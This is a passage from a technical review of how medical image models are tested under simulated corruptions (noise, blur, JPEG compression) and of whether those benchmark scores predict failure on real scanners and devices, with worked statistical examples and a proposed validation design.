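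RandAugment, a general-purpose method that applies random changes of colour, contrast and sharpness, added 3.9 points. On this evidence, corruptions designed for medical images were hardly better than general ones at preparing a network for unfamiliar faults. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the medical corruptions, because RandAugment includes changes of brightness and contrast that also appear in the test. But the medical corruptions may also have an advantage, because the five groups are not fully independent. Pixelation, which is in the digital group, removes fine detail much as blur does, so training on one partly prepares a network for the other.

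A second check is to test on a separate benchmark with different corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes a later set of altered ImageNet photographs whose corruptions look different from those in ImageNet-C. A method that helps on ImageNet-C but not on this set has probably learned ImageNet-C's particular corruptions.

### MediMeta-C and models that never change their answer

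*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced MediMeta-C, which applies the same seven corruptions, each at five levels, to five kinds of image: blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and OCT scans. The corruptions are Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. The paper's description also mentions JPEG compression, but its results do not include it.

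Imam and colleagues present MediMeta-C as an improvement on MedMNIST-C, which they criticise for low resolution and for using different corruptions on different types of image. Using the same corruptions on every type of image does make the types easier to compare. Their criticism of the resolution is weaker, because MedMNIST-C uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard input size for the kind of network they tested.

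They used both benchmarks to test vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions. Their reference model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on everyday pictures. Their own model, RobustMedCLIP, had the lowest mCE in seven of the ten comparisons. For blood cells in MediMeta-C, its mCE was 70.1%, although its accuracy fell from 80% on clean images to 43% on corrupted ones. CLIP's accuracy stayed at about 18%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cell types. RobustMedCLIP had also trained on a tenth of each dataset's training images and the other models had not, so much of its lead comes from that training.

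The results for breast ultrasound show a more serious weakness in the method. UniMedCLIP had the best mCE there, 64.7%, but its accuracy was the same 73.08% (114 of 156 images) on the clean images and under all seven corruptions. The model almost certainly gave every image the same answer. It did much the same on mammograms, where its accuracy was 39.57% throughout. Balanced error would have exposed the problem, because a model that gives every image the same answer in a two-class task always has a balanced error of 50%.

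In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) used MediMeta-C to test whether vision-language models can recognise poor images. They had 16 models rate image quality from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by an average of 20.6%, but brightness changes lowered them by only 0.8%. Some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. A clinic could not rely on these models to reject poor images before diagnosis.

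### Forty alterations and five ways to fine-tune

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of fault, with 40 alterations across eight imaging types. Twelve are general, such as noise and blur. The other 28 imitate faults specific to one imaging type, such as streaks from metal in CT or bubbles in endoscopy (video from a camera inside the body).

They tested two large segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, and compared several ways of fine-tuning them. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. LoRA, a popular method that needs less computation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. The researchers scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 and 140 pixels that share 90 have an IoU of 90/150, or 0.60, and a Dice score of 0.75.

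Averaged over both models, the alterations lowered IoU by 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method largely determines robustness. Separating the two models gives a less general picture:

| Model | Method | IoU, clean | Loss under general alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | Full | 0.910 | 0.021 |
| MedSAM | LoRA | 0.833 | 0.025 |
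| SAM-Med2D | Full | 0.896 | 0.019 |
| SAM-Med2D | LoRA | 0.767 | 0.051 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D. With MedSAM, LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning on three of the five datasets. LoRA scored much lower on clean images for both models, but it may have been undertrained, because the researchers gave every method the same learning rate and number of training rounds, which may not have suited LoRA. Full fine-tuning is still the better choice on these results, because it was more accurate on clean images and no less robust on average.

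Nine of the 15 faults that harmed segmentation most were specific to one imaging type. The worst included motion in OCT and light reflections. For the fully fine-tuned MedSAM, these type-specific faults caused a larger loss than general faults on the skin dataset and both glaucoma datasets, so testing only with general noise and blur would have underestimated the loss there. They caused a smaller loss on brain MRI and endoscopy.

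The benchmark also covers five models that combine images and language. On questions about medical images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on altered ones, while GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost about six. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models with newer ones. Cui and colleagues also tested MedGemma, a medical model, and its successor, MedGemma 1.5. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the two MedGemma models drew boxes around named structures with 65.4% and 69.2% accuracy on clean images, but only 22.3% and 29.0% on altered ones.

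Captions barely changed, and Cui and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that fine-tuning makes models fragile. But the task may explain the difference, because only drawing a box requires precise location. They also scored captions by how many words matched a reference text, which can miss a wrong diagnosis in an otherwise similar sentence.

### What JPEG compression does to a small lesion

JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the finer patterns, so many of their strengths become zero. Because JPEG rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks may no longer meet smoothly, and heavy compression leaves a visible grid of squares. It also leaves faint ripples near sharp edges.

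JPEG compression can erase a lesion a few pixels wide because the lesion's signal is spread thinly over many patterns. Suppose a block has even brightness except for one pixel that is 20 grey levels darker, on a scale of 256. The dot adds less than 5 units to the strength of any one pattern. At a quality setting of 50 out of 100, common JPEG software rounds each strength to the nearest multiple of a step size that is at least 10, so every pattern that could show the dot becomes zero and the block turns into a flat square. A 2 × 2 pixel dot with the same contrast partly survives but looks blurred. Many programs also store colour at half the resolution, which further weakens a small red dot on an orange background.

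The lesions most at risk from compression are microaneurysms in retinal photographs and specks of calcium in mammograms. *Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Microaneurysms Detection* notes that ophthalmologists often overlook microaneurysms even without compression.

The clearest published example, however, is a false alarm described in *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*. A model correctly cleared a photograph of a healthy retina stored as a 350 KB file, but reported referable diabetic retinopathy after the researchers compressed the file to 150 KB. A map of the areas that most influenced the result suggested that the model had mistaken square patterns created by compression for disease. This example shows that compression can add apparent lesions as well as remove real ones, though one photograph can't establish how often this happens.

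Other studies find effects at moderate settings. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that moderate to heavy compression significantly reduces performance on ordinary computer vision tasks. In *Quantifying the effect of image compression on supervised learning applications* (2020), a microscopy study, reducing the number of grey levels and compressing the images to a tenth of their size could shift a model's output by more than ten times the uncertainty in its prediction. Most slide scanners use JPEG or the newer JPEG2000, according to *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*.

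Benchmarks may reproduce JPEG compression badly, because they often shrink images before corrupting them. If a retinal photograph 2,240 pixels wide shrinks to 224, a microaneurysm 10 pixels across becomes a single pixel. One JPEG block, which is 8 pixels wide, then covers an area that was 80 pixels wide in the original. In a clinic, the camera's software compresses the full-size image, so the blocks are much smaller relative to the lesions. A test of compression should therefore compress the full-size image first and shrink it afterwards, as the clinic's system would.

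### Choosing the severity levels

Level 3 severity means different things in different benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a wide range of levels, from "negligible to pulverizing". Di Salvo and colleagues reviewed earlier work on each type of image and set the levels themselves. For one dataset, the brightness multiplier might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5.

Cui and colleagues set the severity of each alteration by formula, adjusting it until the structural similarity between the altered and original images fell within a set range, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. This makes the levels consistent by one measure, but structural similarity is an average over the whole image, so blur that removes a speck of calcium hardly affects it. Moving the whole image sideways by a few pixels can lower it a great deal, although no diagnostic information is lost, and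 the benchmark includes such movements. Some alterations never reached level 5, so the averages at different levels do not cover exactly the same faults.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 24,894 questions about images with 18 types of degradation. Three radiologists set the severity levels after viewing each type across a continuous range of strengths. Level 1 is the highest strength that left the diagnostic features intact, and level 2 is the strength at which diagnosis was difficult but still possible.

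This is the most defensible of these methods, but a level of degradation that leaves a large tumour visible may still hide a small one. The radiologists therefore also checked every degraded image with its question. They discarded about 8.3% of the image-question pairs because the image no longer showed what the question required or because a reader could answer from the text alone.

Skipping this check could noticeably lower the scores. If 8.3% of the images in a test had lost the relevant feature, a model would have to guess on those. With four answers to choose from and 80% accuracy on the remaining images, it would score about 75% overall, an unavoidable loss of nearly five points. The 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested lost an average of only about three points on the degraded images. These models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have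 since replaced. Many of the models remained highly consistent in their answers even as their accuracy fell, so consistency was a poor warning sign.

Testers can also ask readers how severe a fault they can tolerate. In *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, three pathologists each chose the strongest compression at which they would still feel comfortable doing one of the tasks. In *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024), two radiologists compared pairs of scans compressed by different amounts. They picked the clearer scan more reliably as the compression increased, and were almost always right at a ratio of 50. It is fair to test any model at a severity level where readers cannot distinguish the image from the original. At a level where readers refuse to give a diagnosis, the model should probably refuse as well, and the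 benchmark should give it credit for refusing.

### How often the faults occur

Even a corruption mild enough to leave the diagnosis visible is irrelevant if it never happens. Zoom blur, for example, is a doubtful choice for mammograms or chest X-rays. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as the result of a camera moving quickly towards an object, which an X-ray machine does not do. Imam and colleagues argue that the effect can represent rapid changes in focus, which is more plausible for a retinal camera.

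Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in practice. But their benchmark gives all 15 corruptions and all five levels equal weight, and most medical benchmarks do the same. A department that sees mild blur every day and severe blur once a year would learn little from such an average. Boone and colleagues gave milder levels more weight for MRI, which is more realistic. A hospital could estimate its own weights by grading a few hundred recent images, including rejected ones.

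### Why the tests are still worth running

Corruption tests are still useful despite these weaknesses. They need few resources and give repeatable results if the altered files stay the same, so a developer can run them on every new version of a model.

Each altered image also has a clean copy for comparison, which makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose mild blur makes a model misread 35 of 1,000 images it had read correctly, and correctly read 15 it had misread. The net loss of two percentage points is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the blur reduced accuracy. If the same loss appeared between two separate groups of 1,000 patients, with accuracy near 90%, it would be only about 1.5 times its standard error. The tester would also have to consider whether differences between the patients explained the loss.

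The tests are most informative when a model fails on mildly corrupted images. If ordinary compression makes the model refer a patient with a healthy retina, the developer has a fault to fix, whichever camera the clinic uses. A pass is harder to interpret because a new device may change the image in ways that the benchmark does not include.

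## Do synthetic corruption scores predict failure on real devices?

Imam and colleagues designed MediMeta-C to imitate the changes that hospitals see in practice. If a benchmark imitated those changes well enough, a hospital could run it instead of collecting labelled images from a new scanner. Whether that would work depends partly on what the hospital wants to predict.

Someone testing a model may want to know how much performance it will lose on a new device. For example, three models might be equally accurate on clean images, then lose 4, 6 and 8 points on corrupted images and 12, 18 and 24 points on a new device. The results on corrupted images would rank the models correctly but understate every loss by two thirds.

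The hospital may instead want to know which model to buy. If three models lose 5, 10 and 15 points on corrupted images but 15, 10 and 5 points, respectively, on the new device, the predicted average loss is correct, but a hospital choosing by the corrupted-image results would buy the model that loses the most on the new device.

A developer may have the narrower problem of finding which of many retrained copies will fail. The copies have nearly the same ordinary score, so a test that can distinguish a good design from a bad one may be useless for distinguishing the copies. Success at one of these three tasks is weak evidence of success at the other two.

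### The size of the loss

In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) compared how simulated and real changes affect LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. They fine-tuned it on questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, then measured its relative robustness, which is its score on the changed test divided by its score on the ordinary one. For example, a fall from 87% to 53% correct gives a relative robustness of 61%.

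The simulated changes were blur, noise and extra brightness at three strengths. For the real changes, the researchers trained one version of the model without X-rays and another without questions about organ size, then tested each version on what had been left out of its training. Closed questions, unlike open ones, offer a fixed choice of answers, such as yes or no.

| Change in the test | No X-rays in training, closed | No X-rays in training, open | No size questions in training, closed | No size questions in training, open |
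|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low corruption | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Medium corruption | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| High corruption | 87% | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Real change | 75% | 79% | 61% | 97% |

In three of the four columns, the real change lowered the model's score more than the strongest corruption did. The exception was open questions about size, where the model kept 97% of its score.

None of these changes involved a new make of scanner. A question about size gives the model a new task, and a switch from CT and MRI to X-rays is much larger than a switch between two CT scanners. The questions also changed with the images. Kahl and colleagues trained a version of the model that received no images, and on the X-ray questions it kept only 85% of its score on closed questions and 60% on open ones. The appearance of the X-rays can't explain those losses. The study shows that a model can be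 robust to corruption and still fail badly on another kind of change, but it is only indirect evidence about scanners.

A tester can also produce almost any simulated performance loss by choosing the severity. Relative robustness on closed questions fell from 98% to 87% as the corruption grew stronger, and more blur would presumably have lowered it further. A match between simulated and real losses is therefore weak evidence that the simulation predicts real failures, unless the tester set the severity beforehand from measurements of real images.

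Some studies test models on both simulated and real faults but combine the results. *DepthPolyp* (2026) tests models that outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopy video. Five models trained on clean frames lost between 15.5% and 22.4% of their Dice score on a "noisy" test set. That set mixed simulated faults with real blurred and glaring frames, so the result doesn't show whether both lowered the score by similar amounts, which separate scores on the same images could have shown.

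Chest X-rays allow a better comparison of simulated and real faults. In *CheXphoto*, Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) displayed X-rays on a monitor and photographed them with phones, as a doctor might before sending one to a colleague. They also altered the original files to imitate such photographs, changing the contrast and brightness and adding glare, tilt and moiré (the stripes that appear when a camera photographs a screen). The paper introduces the dataset but does not report how well any model did on either version.

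*CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested eight leading chest X-ray models on real phone photographs of 668 X-rays. The average AUC fell from 0.871 on the original files to 0.856 on the photographs. All eight models did significantly worse, but five still did about as well as radiologists. To know whether synthetic scores would have predicted this drop, we would also need the same eight models' scores on the imitation photographs. A benchmark with strong blur or noise could easily have predicted a much larger loss and led a hospital to reject a usable model.

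### A bone age model at a new site and under simulated faults

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray to check whether the skeleton is developing normally. Researchers have tested one bone-age model, made by the company 16Bit, on both outside images and images with simulated faults. The model won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

*Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model* reports that the model's average error barely changed on outside images. It was 6.8 months on 1,425 images from the competition's validation set and 6.9 months on 1,202 images from a separate collection, the Digital Hand Atlas.

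Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, summarise the stress test, which they published in the journal Radiology: Artificial Intelligence. They rotated and flipped images from both collections, swapped black and white, and changed the brightness, contrast and resolution. According to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, 15 of 21 alterations changed the average error significantly, always for the worse. On the Digital Hand Atlas, 57% of the alterations also led to significantly more errors large enough to change a diagnosis. (Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* wrongly gives this figure as the share of the model's readings that contained such errors.)

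The simulated tests greatly overestimated the average error at a new site. But the model may still be as sensitive to these faults as the tests suggested. Both collections were carefully curated, so they probably contained few sideways or badly exposed images, and a busy hospital might produce more. On the other hand, Santomartino and colleagues did not check the quality of every altered image, and staff might have retaken some of those X-rays before the model received them.

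Despite the good average on outside images, the model made errors that would have changed the diagnosis on 194 of the 1,202 unaltered X-rays (16%). The RSNA images came without the children's actual ages, which researchers need to count such errors, so it is unclear whether this rate was worse than on familiar data.

Flipping the image, adjusting the contrast and adding an "L" marker made no significant difference to the average error on the RSNA images, but all three increased it on the outside dataset, the Digital Hand Atlas. The RSNA set was larger, so a shortage of images does not explain the lack of effect there. The model was apparently less robust to these changes on the outside images, although its average error on the two sets was nearly the same before the changes.

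As with MedMNIST-C, a developer can improve a model's score on a simulated test by training it on the same alterations. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) presents a newer bone age model trained this way. Its average error was 5.6 months, compared with the older model's 6.8 months on unaltered images. This does not show that the newer model would do better at another hospital, because the stress test used altered copies of the validation images.

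### Ranking different models

The best-known negative result on ranking comes from everyday photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks. A better network tends to score higher on every test, so they separated robustness from general accuracy with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the new data − β

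β is the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same clean score as the tested model typically reach on the new data. If they typically reach 70% and the tested model reaches 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

Taori and colleagues compared networks' robustness on corrupted photographs with their robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original test set. Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24, so robustness to corruption accounted for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in robustness on the new photographs.

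ImageNetV2 is a poor stand-in for a new scanner, because nobody set out to change the camera or the image quality. Clean accuracy also explained nearly all the variation between ordinary networks on it, which left very little for corruption scores to predict. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other sets of unaltered images, including video frames.

Some corruptions were better predictors than others. Scores on brightness and Gaussian blur tracked results on new datasets more closely than most, but training a network on either corruption did little to make it more robust on those datasets. A combination of two more elaborate augmentation methods did better on a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Training on simulated changes can therefore improve robustness to real ones,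 but it did so only occasionally.

A later study of driving scenes reached a much more positive conclusion. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every part of a scene, such as the road, cars and pedestrians. They compared each model's score on simulated corruptions at severity level 3 with its score on real pictures taken at night or in rain, snow or fog.

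| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably show which real conditions it can predict. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter rather than darker. Medical testers who add simulated "scanner noise" should likewise check that it resembles the noise from the actual scanner.

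The evidence doesn't support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to go out and photograph real conditions, partly because two of the individual correlations are so weak. Clean accuracy could also explain the strong average correlation, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with each of the two scores, the scores would have a correlation of 0.76 (0.87 × 0.87) with each other even if nothing else connected them.

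An invented example with six models makes the problem easier to see:

| Model | Score on corrupted images | Score on new device |
|---|---|---|
| Weak A | 50% | 41% |
| Weak B | 52% | 44% |
| Weak C | 54% | 41% |
| Strong D | 70% | 61% |
| Strong E | 72% | 64% |
| Strong F | 74% | 61% |

Across all six models, the correlation is 0.98, but it is exactly zero among the three weak models and among the three strong ones. The corrupted images separate strong models from weak ones, which the ordinary test would probably have done too. A hospital would already have rejected A, B and C, and the corrupted images would not help it choose between D, E and F.

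The driving study probably includes a mixture like this. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same university, tested 76 models of this type. Models built on transformers were somewhat more accurate than those built on older convolutional networks on ordinary images, and much better on corrupted ones. Pooling the two families widens the range of scores, which tends to raise the correlation. To find out whether the corruption scores improve the prediction, researchers would have to repeat the analysis within each family or among models with similar clean scores.

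Medical studies that report both simulated-fault and real-device scores for the same models are hard to find. Pu and colleagues come close to reporting both. In their tests, OmniSyn scored highest on both external MRI datasets and also outscored the other models under simulated motion, noise and lower resolution. But it already ranked first on clean internal images, so those scores alone would have identified the best model on the external data.

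Training experiments provide some indirect evidence. If robustness to noise carried over to new scanners, training on noisy images should improve results on them. Guo and colleagues trained with ten strengths of Gaussian noise on one MRI and two CT datasets. None improved results on scans from other manufacturers' machines, and noise also lowered performance on familiar scanners.

The noise may have been too strong. Guo and colleagues rescaled each image to a standard deviation of 1, and their weakest noise also had a standard deviation of 1. If they added the noise after rescaling, even the weakest noise varied as much as the image itself. Other simulated changes have worked better, such as the heavy augmentation that the best M&Ms teams used and the simulated motion that made brain outlines more consistent on real scans. The experiment is therefore evidence against using plain noise to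 imitate a new scanner, not against simulation in general.

### Picking out the copy that will fail

Failure on real devices is hardest to predict among retrained copies of the same model, because they lack the large differences in quality that raise the correlation in a mixed group. When D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of networks trained on photographs, a copy's accuracy on one corruption barely predicted its accuracy on another, which gives little reason to expect better predictions for real devices. A corruption that closely resembled a particular device might predict accuracy on it better, but showing this would take far more copies than most studies train.

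With ten copies, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The next table shows how this threshold falls as the number of copies rises. Its last two columns give the approximate chance that a study would detect a correlation of a given strength.

| Copies | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
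|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 60% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.20 | Over 99% | 85% |

A study of ten copies would therefore miss a moderately useful test about 70% of the time. If it found a correlation of 0.65, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.9, so the test could be anywhere from worthless to excellent.

Small test sets make the link harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between model copies' scores on corrupted images and on a new device is 0.8. If sampling noise causes half of the variance between copies on the device and a tenth of it on the corrupted images, the expected measured correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.54. With ten copies, a correlation of that size would not be statistically significant. Finding no significant correlation in a device test with a few hundred images is therefore weak evidence that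 simulated tests do not predict performance on the device.

Researchers can also find a link that does not exist. Suppose they test 15 corruptions and none has a real connection with the device. If the tests are treated as independent, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will pass the 5% significance threshold. A paper that reports only the best of the 15 would make a chance result look convincing.

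Even a modest correlation could be useful in practice. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a model and keeps the one that scores best on corrupted images. If the correlation is 0.65 and the copies' true scores on the new device have a standard deviation of one point, the chosen copy will on average score about one point higher than a randomly picked one. With a correlation of 0.3, the average gain is about half a point. Choosing a copy this way takes little extra work once the copies are trained, but it would rarely justify skipping a test on the device.

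### How to run a valid comparison

A fair test needs images of the same patients or slides from two real devices, and a corruption that imitates the difference between them. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Divide the patients into three groups, and keep every image from the new device out of training.
2. Use the first group to measure how the devices differ in noise, sharpness, brightness, contrast and colour. Set the corruption to reproduce those differences, without looking at any model's errors.
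3. Train about 100 copies that differ only in their random seed.
4. Score the copies on clean and corrupted images of the second group, taken on the old device.
5. Publish the predictions, including the average loss, the order of the copies and a list of those most likely to fail.
6. Score the copies on both devices' images of the third group and compare the results with the predictions.

Separate patient groups are necessary because shared patients can create a false correlation. If each copy's clean, corrupted and new-device scores vary independently and by the same amount, the two losses (clean minus corrupted and clean minus new device) will still have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the same clean score. A copy that scored high on the clean images by chance would appear to lose a lot on both tests, so the simulation would seem to predict real failures.

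The third group needs many patients. Suppose the copies' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, and each copy is effectively guessing, with even odds of being right, on a tenth of the images. With 1,000 patients, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about 80% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between copies. With 250 patients, only half of the variance does.

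For comparison, the researchers should also predict the order of the copies from the clean scores alone and from a standard corruption benchmark. If the clean scores predict it just as well, the corrupted images have added nothing. If the fitted corruption predicts the order but the standard benchmark does not, developers would need to measure each new device before simulating it, which takes some images from the device but few or no expert labels.

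The researchers also need repeat images from the old device as a baseline. If the predictions of a copy of the model change almost as much between these repeats as between devices, the new device is not the main problem.

A fitted corruption could still fail because the measurements missed a difference between the scanners. For example, two scanners might match in average noise and sharpness while one vendor's software sharpens small bright spots more than large ones. Researchers could look for such differences by comparing the corrupted old images with the real new ones, especially around lesions. This would show whether the failure came from the simulation or from how the model copies responded to small remaining differences.

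Pathology is the easiest field for this experiment because it has paired slide scans. Chest X-rays are another good choice because the images already exist. Phillips and colleagues photographed 10,507 X-rays of 3,000 patients with a Nokia phone and also produced simulated photographs of the same X-rays. These patients belong to the training set of CheXpert, a collection covering 65,240 patients, so most existing CheXpert models were probably trained on the originals. A researcher could train many copies of a model on the remaining patients and use the photographs as a large test set.

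The labels come from radiology reports, so they would be weaker than those in the official 668-image test. The simulation would also need improving, because Phillips and colleagues changed brightness and contrast by set factors and placed the glare at random, without fitting these changes to the Nokia photographs. Their code is public, so another team could adjust the settings to match a sample of those photographs.

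A physician also photographed 1,000 of the same X-rays with an iPhone. Researchers could therefore measure how well the copies' results on the Nokia photos predict their results on the iPhone photos, and use that as a benchmark for the simulation. If results from one real phone poorly predict results from another, there is little reason to expect a simulated phone to do better. However, this experiment would test only a change of phone, and a change of X-ray machine might affect the copies differently.

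### What each kind of test is good for

Tests on simulated faults work best as early warnings, because a developer can run them before a new scanner goes on sale. Santomartino and colleagues recommend stress tests before deployment, along with image quality checks and supervision by a doctor.

A simulated test can be useful even if its warnings are often wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 models would fail on a new device, and the test flags 24 of them along with 21 of the other 70. About 53% of the flagged models would fail (24 of 45), compared with 11% of the models that passed (6 of 55). A developer who can afford only a few device tests should start with the flagged models. But a hospital that bought any model that passed would still get one that fails on the device about once in nine purchases. These numbers are invented, and the true error rates of simulated tests for scanners are largely unknown.

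Hospitals have good reasons to insist on testing with images from the real device. Simulations can miss a change in the vendor's processing or a lesion outside a camera's field of view. They also can't show where to set the operating threshold. In Grampian, setting it required mammograms from the upgraded machines. Real images can also show that concerns about a model were unfounded, as they did for several of the chest X-ray models tested on phone photographs.

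The bone age results suggest another use for simulated faults once a hospital has images from its own device. The hospital can alter both these images and familiar ones from the developer, then check whether the model tolerates less change on the hospital's images. This needs no extra patients or labels, and it may show that a model with a good average score on the new device is close to failing there.
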